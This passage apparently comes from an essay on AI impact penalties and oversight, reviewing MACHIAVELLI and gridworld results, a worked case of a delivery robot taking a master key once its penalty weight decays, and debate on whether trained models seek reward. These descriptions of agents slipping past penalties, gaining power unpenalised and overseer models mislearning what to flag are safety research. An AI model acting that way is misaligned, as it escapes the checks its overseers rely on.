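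Tests of the method used two of the MACHIAVELLI text adventures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five overseers, all using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored it for harm, honesty, respect for others' autonomy, fairness and trust. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
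|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In the first game, the 15% target cost the agent no reward. In the second, it cost about a fifth.

These results are weak evidence about penalties on ability, because the overseers were judging the ethics of each action. The method also had a lot of help in this test, since Sonnet counted the violations for every available action and the method used the action with the fewest as its safe default. A designer who can count violations this way already has a good list of harms.

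In another experiment, Overman and Bayati did use attainable utilities. An agent crossed a small grid where eight species of animal were common in summer and scarce in winter, and each auxiliary goal was to avoid harming one species. In a summer example, an agent with λ fixed at 0.2 did 88 units of harm and one with an adjustable λ did 61. In winter, the agent with a fixed λ once stood still for 33 steps and did 19 units of harm. The agent with an adjustable λ explored almost twice as many squares but did 55 units of harm. They consider the winter result a good tradeoff, but it shows that an adjustable λ can lead to more harm when the target allows it.

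This experiment used actual outcomes to set the strength of a capability penalty, which is practical but can weaken the penalty's protection against power the agent has but hasn't used. Suppose the delivery robot's target is 5%, with η = 0.1, and only damage counts as a violation. Each step without damage lowers λ by 0.005, so 200 such steps take it from 1 to 0. The robot can then pick up the master key without a penalty. If it later causes damage with the key, λ rises by 0.095, but the robot already has the key. The designer could count taking the key as a violation, but only if they anticipated that risk.

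Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. It controls how often things go wrong over a long period, but even one catastrophe might be unacceptable.

### Does a trained model pursue the penalized reward?

Most of the arguments about evading penalties assume an agent that searches for the plan with the highest total reward. The researchers programmed the planning agents in the gridworlds to do this, but a trained neural network might not.

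Turner argues in a later essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward shapes a trained model without necessarily becoming its goal. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, making actions that led to high reward more likely. The network may never represent the reward. Turner would call an agent trained to eat pizza a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

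Turner added in 2023 that the essay is about a particular family of training methods. PPO, the algorithm used in the SafeLife experiment, belongs to that family. Critics have replied that the family is too narrow to support broad conclusions, and that today's language models can pursue reward itself.

A model can learn the wrong lesson from reward whether or not it seeks reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who developed a way to measure reward-seeking, give the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right.

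The same could happen with an outcome penalty. If every vase in training stands in the hall, the delivery robot may learn to avoid the hall but still break a vase in the yard. Under a capability penalty, the robot may learn to leave keys alone but still pick up a crowbar. AUP's formula would cover the crowbar, but in SafeLife the formula was used only to compute the reward during training, and the trained agent didn't calculate attainable utility before acting.

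This weakens a main argument for capability penalties, that they cover dangers the designer didn't foresee. A trained model gets that benefit only if its training was varied enough for it to learn the general lesson. SafeLife's smaller improvement with more levels suggests this could be difficult. But a trained model won't necessarily exploit loopholes such as Armstrong's helper just because the formula allows them. It would have to discover them in training or have some other reason to use them.

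On AXRP, Turner said he was less hopeful about impact penalties as a way to make very capable AI safe, partly because they define a better objective but don't ensure that training produces a system that pursues it.

Designers can partly avoid the problem by applying the penalty while the agent is working. Calibrated Collective Oversight scores the available actions before the agent takes one, so it could respond to a crowbar that never appeared in training. But this requires computing the penalty at every step. With five overseers and about five possible actions, each move in the text adventures needed about 25 scores. The overseers were also trained models, so they too could have learned the wrong criteria for what to flag.
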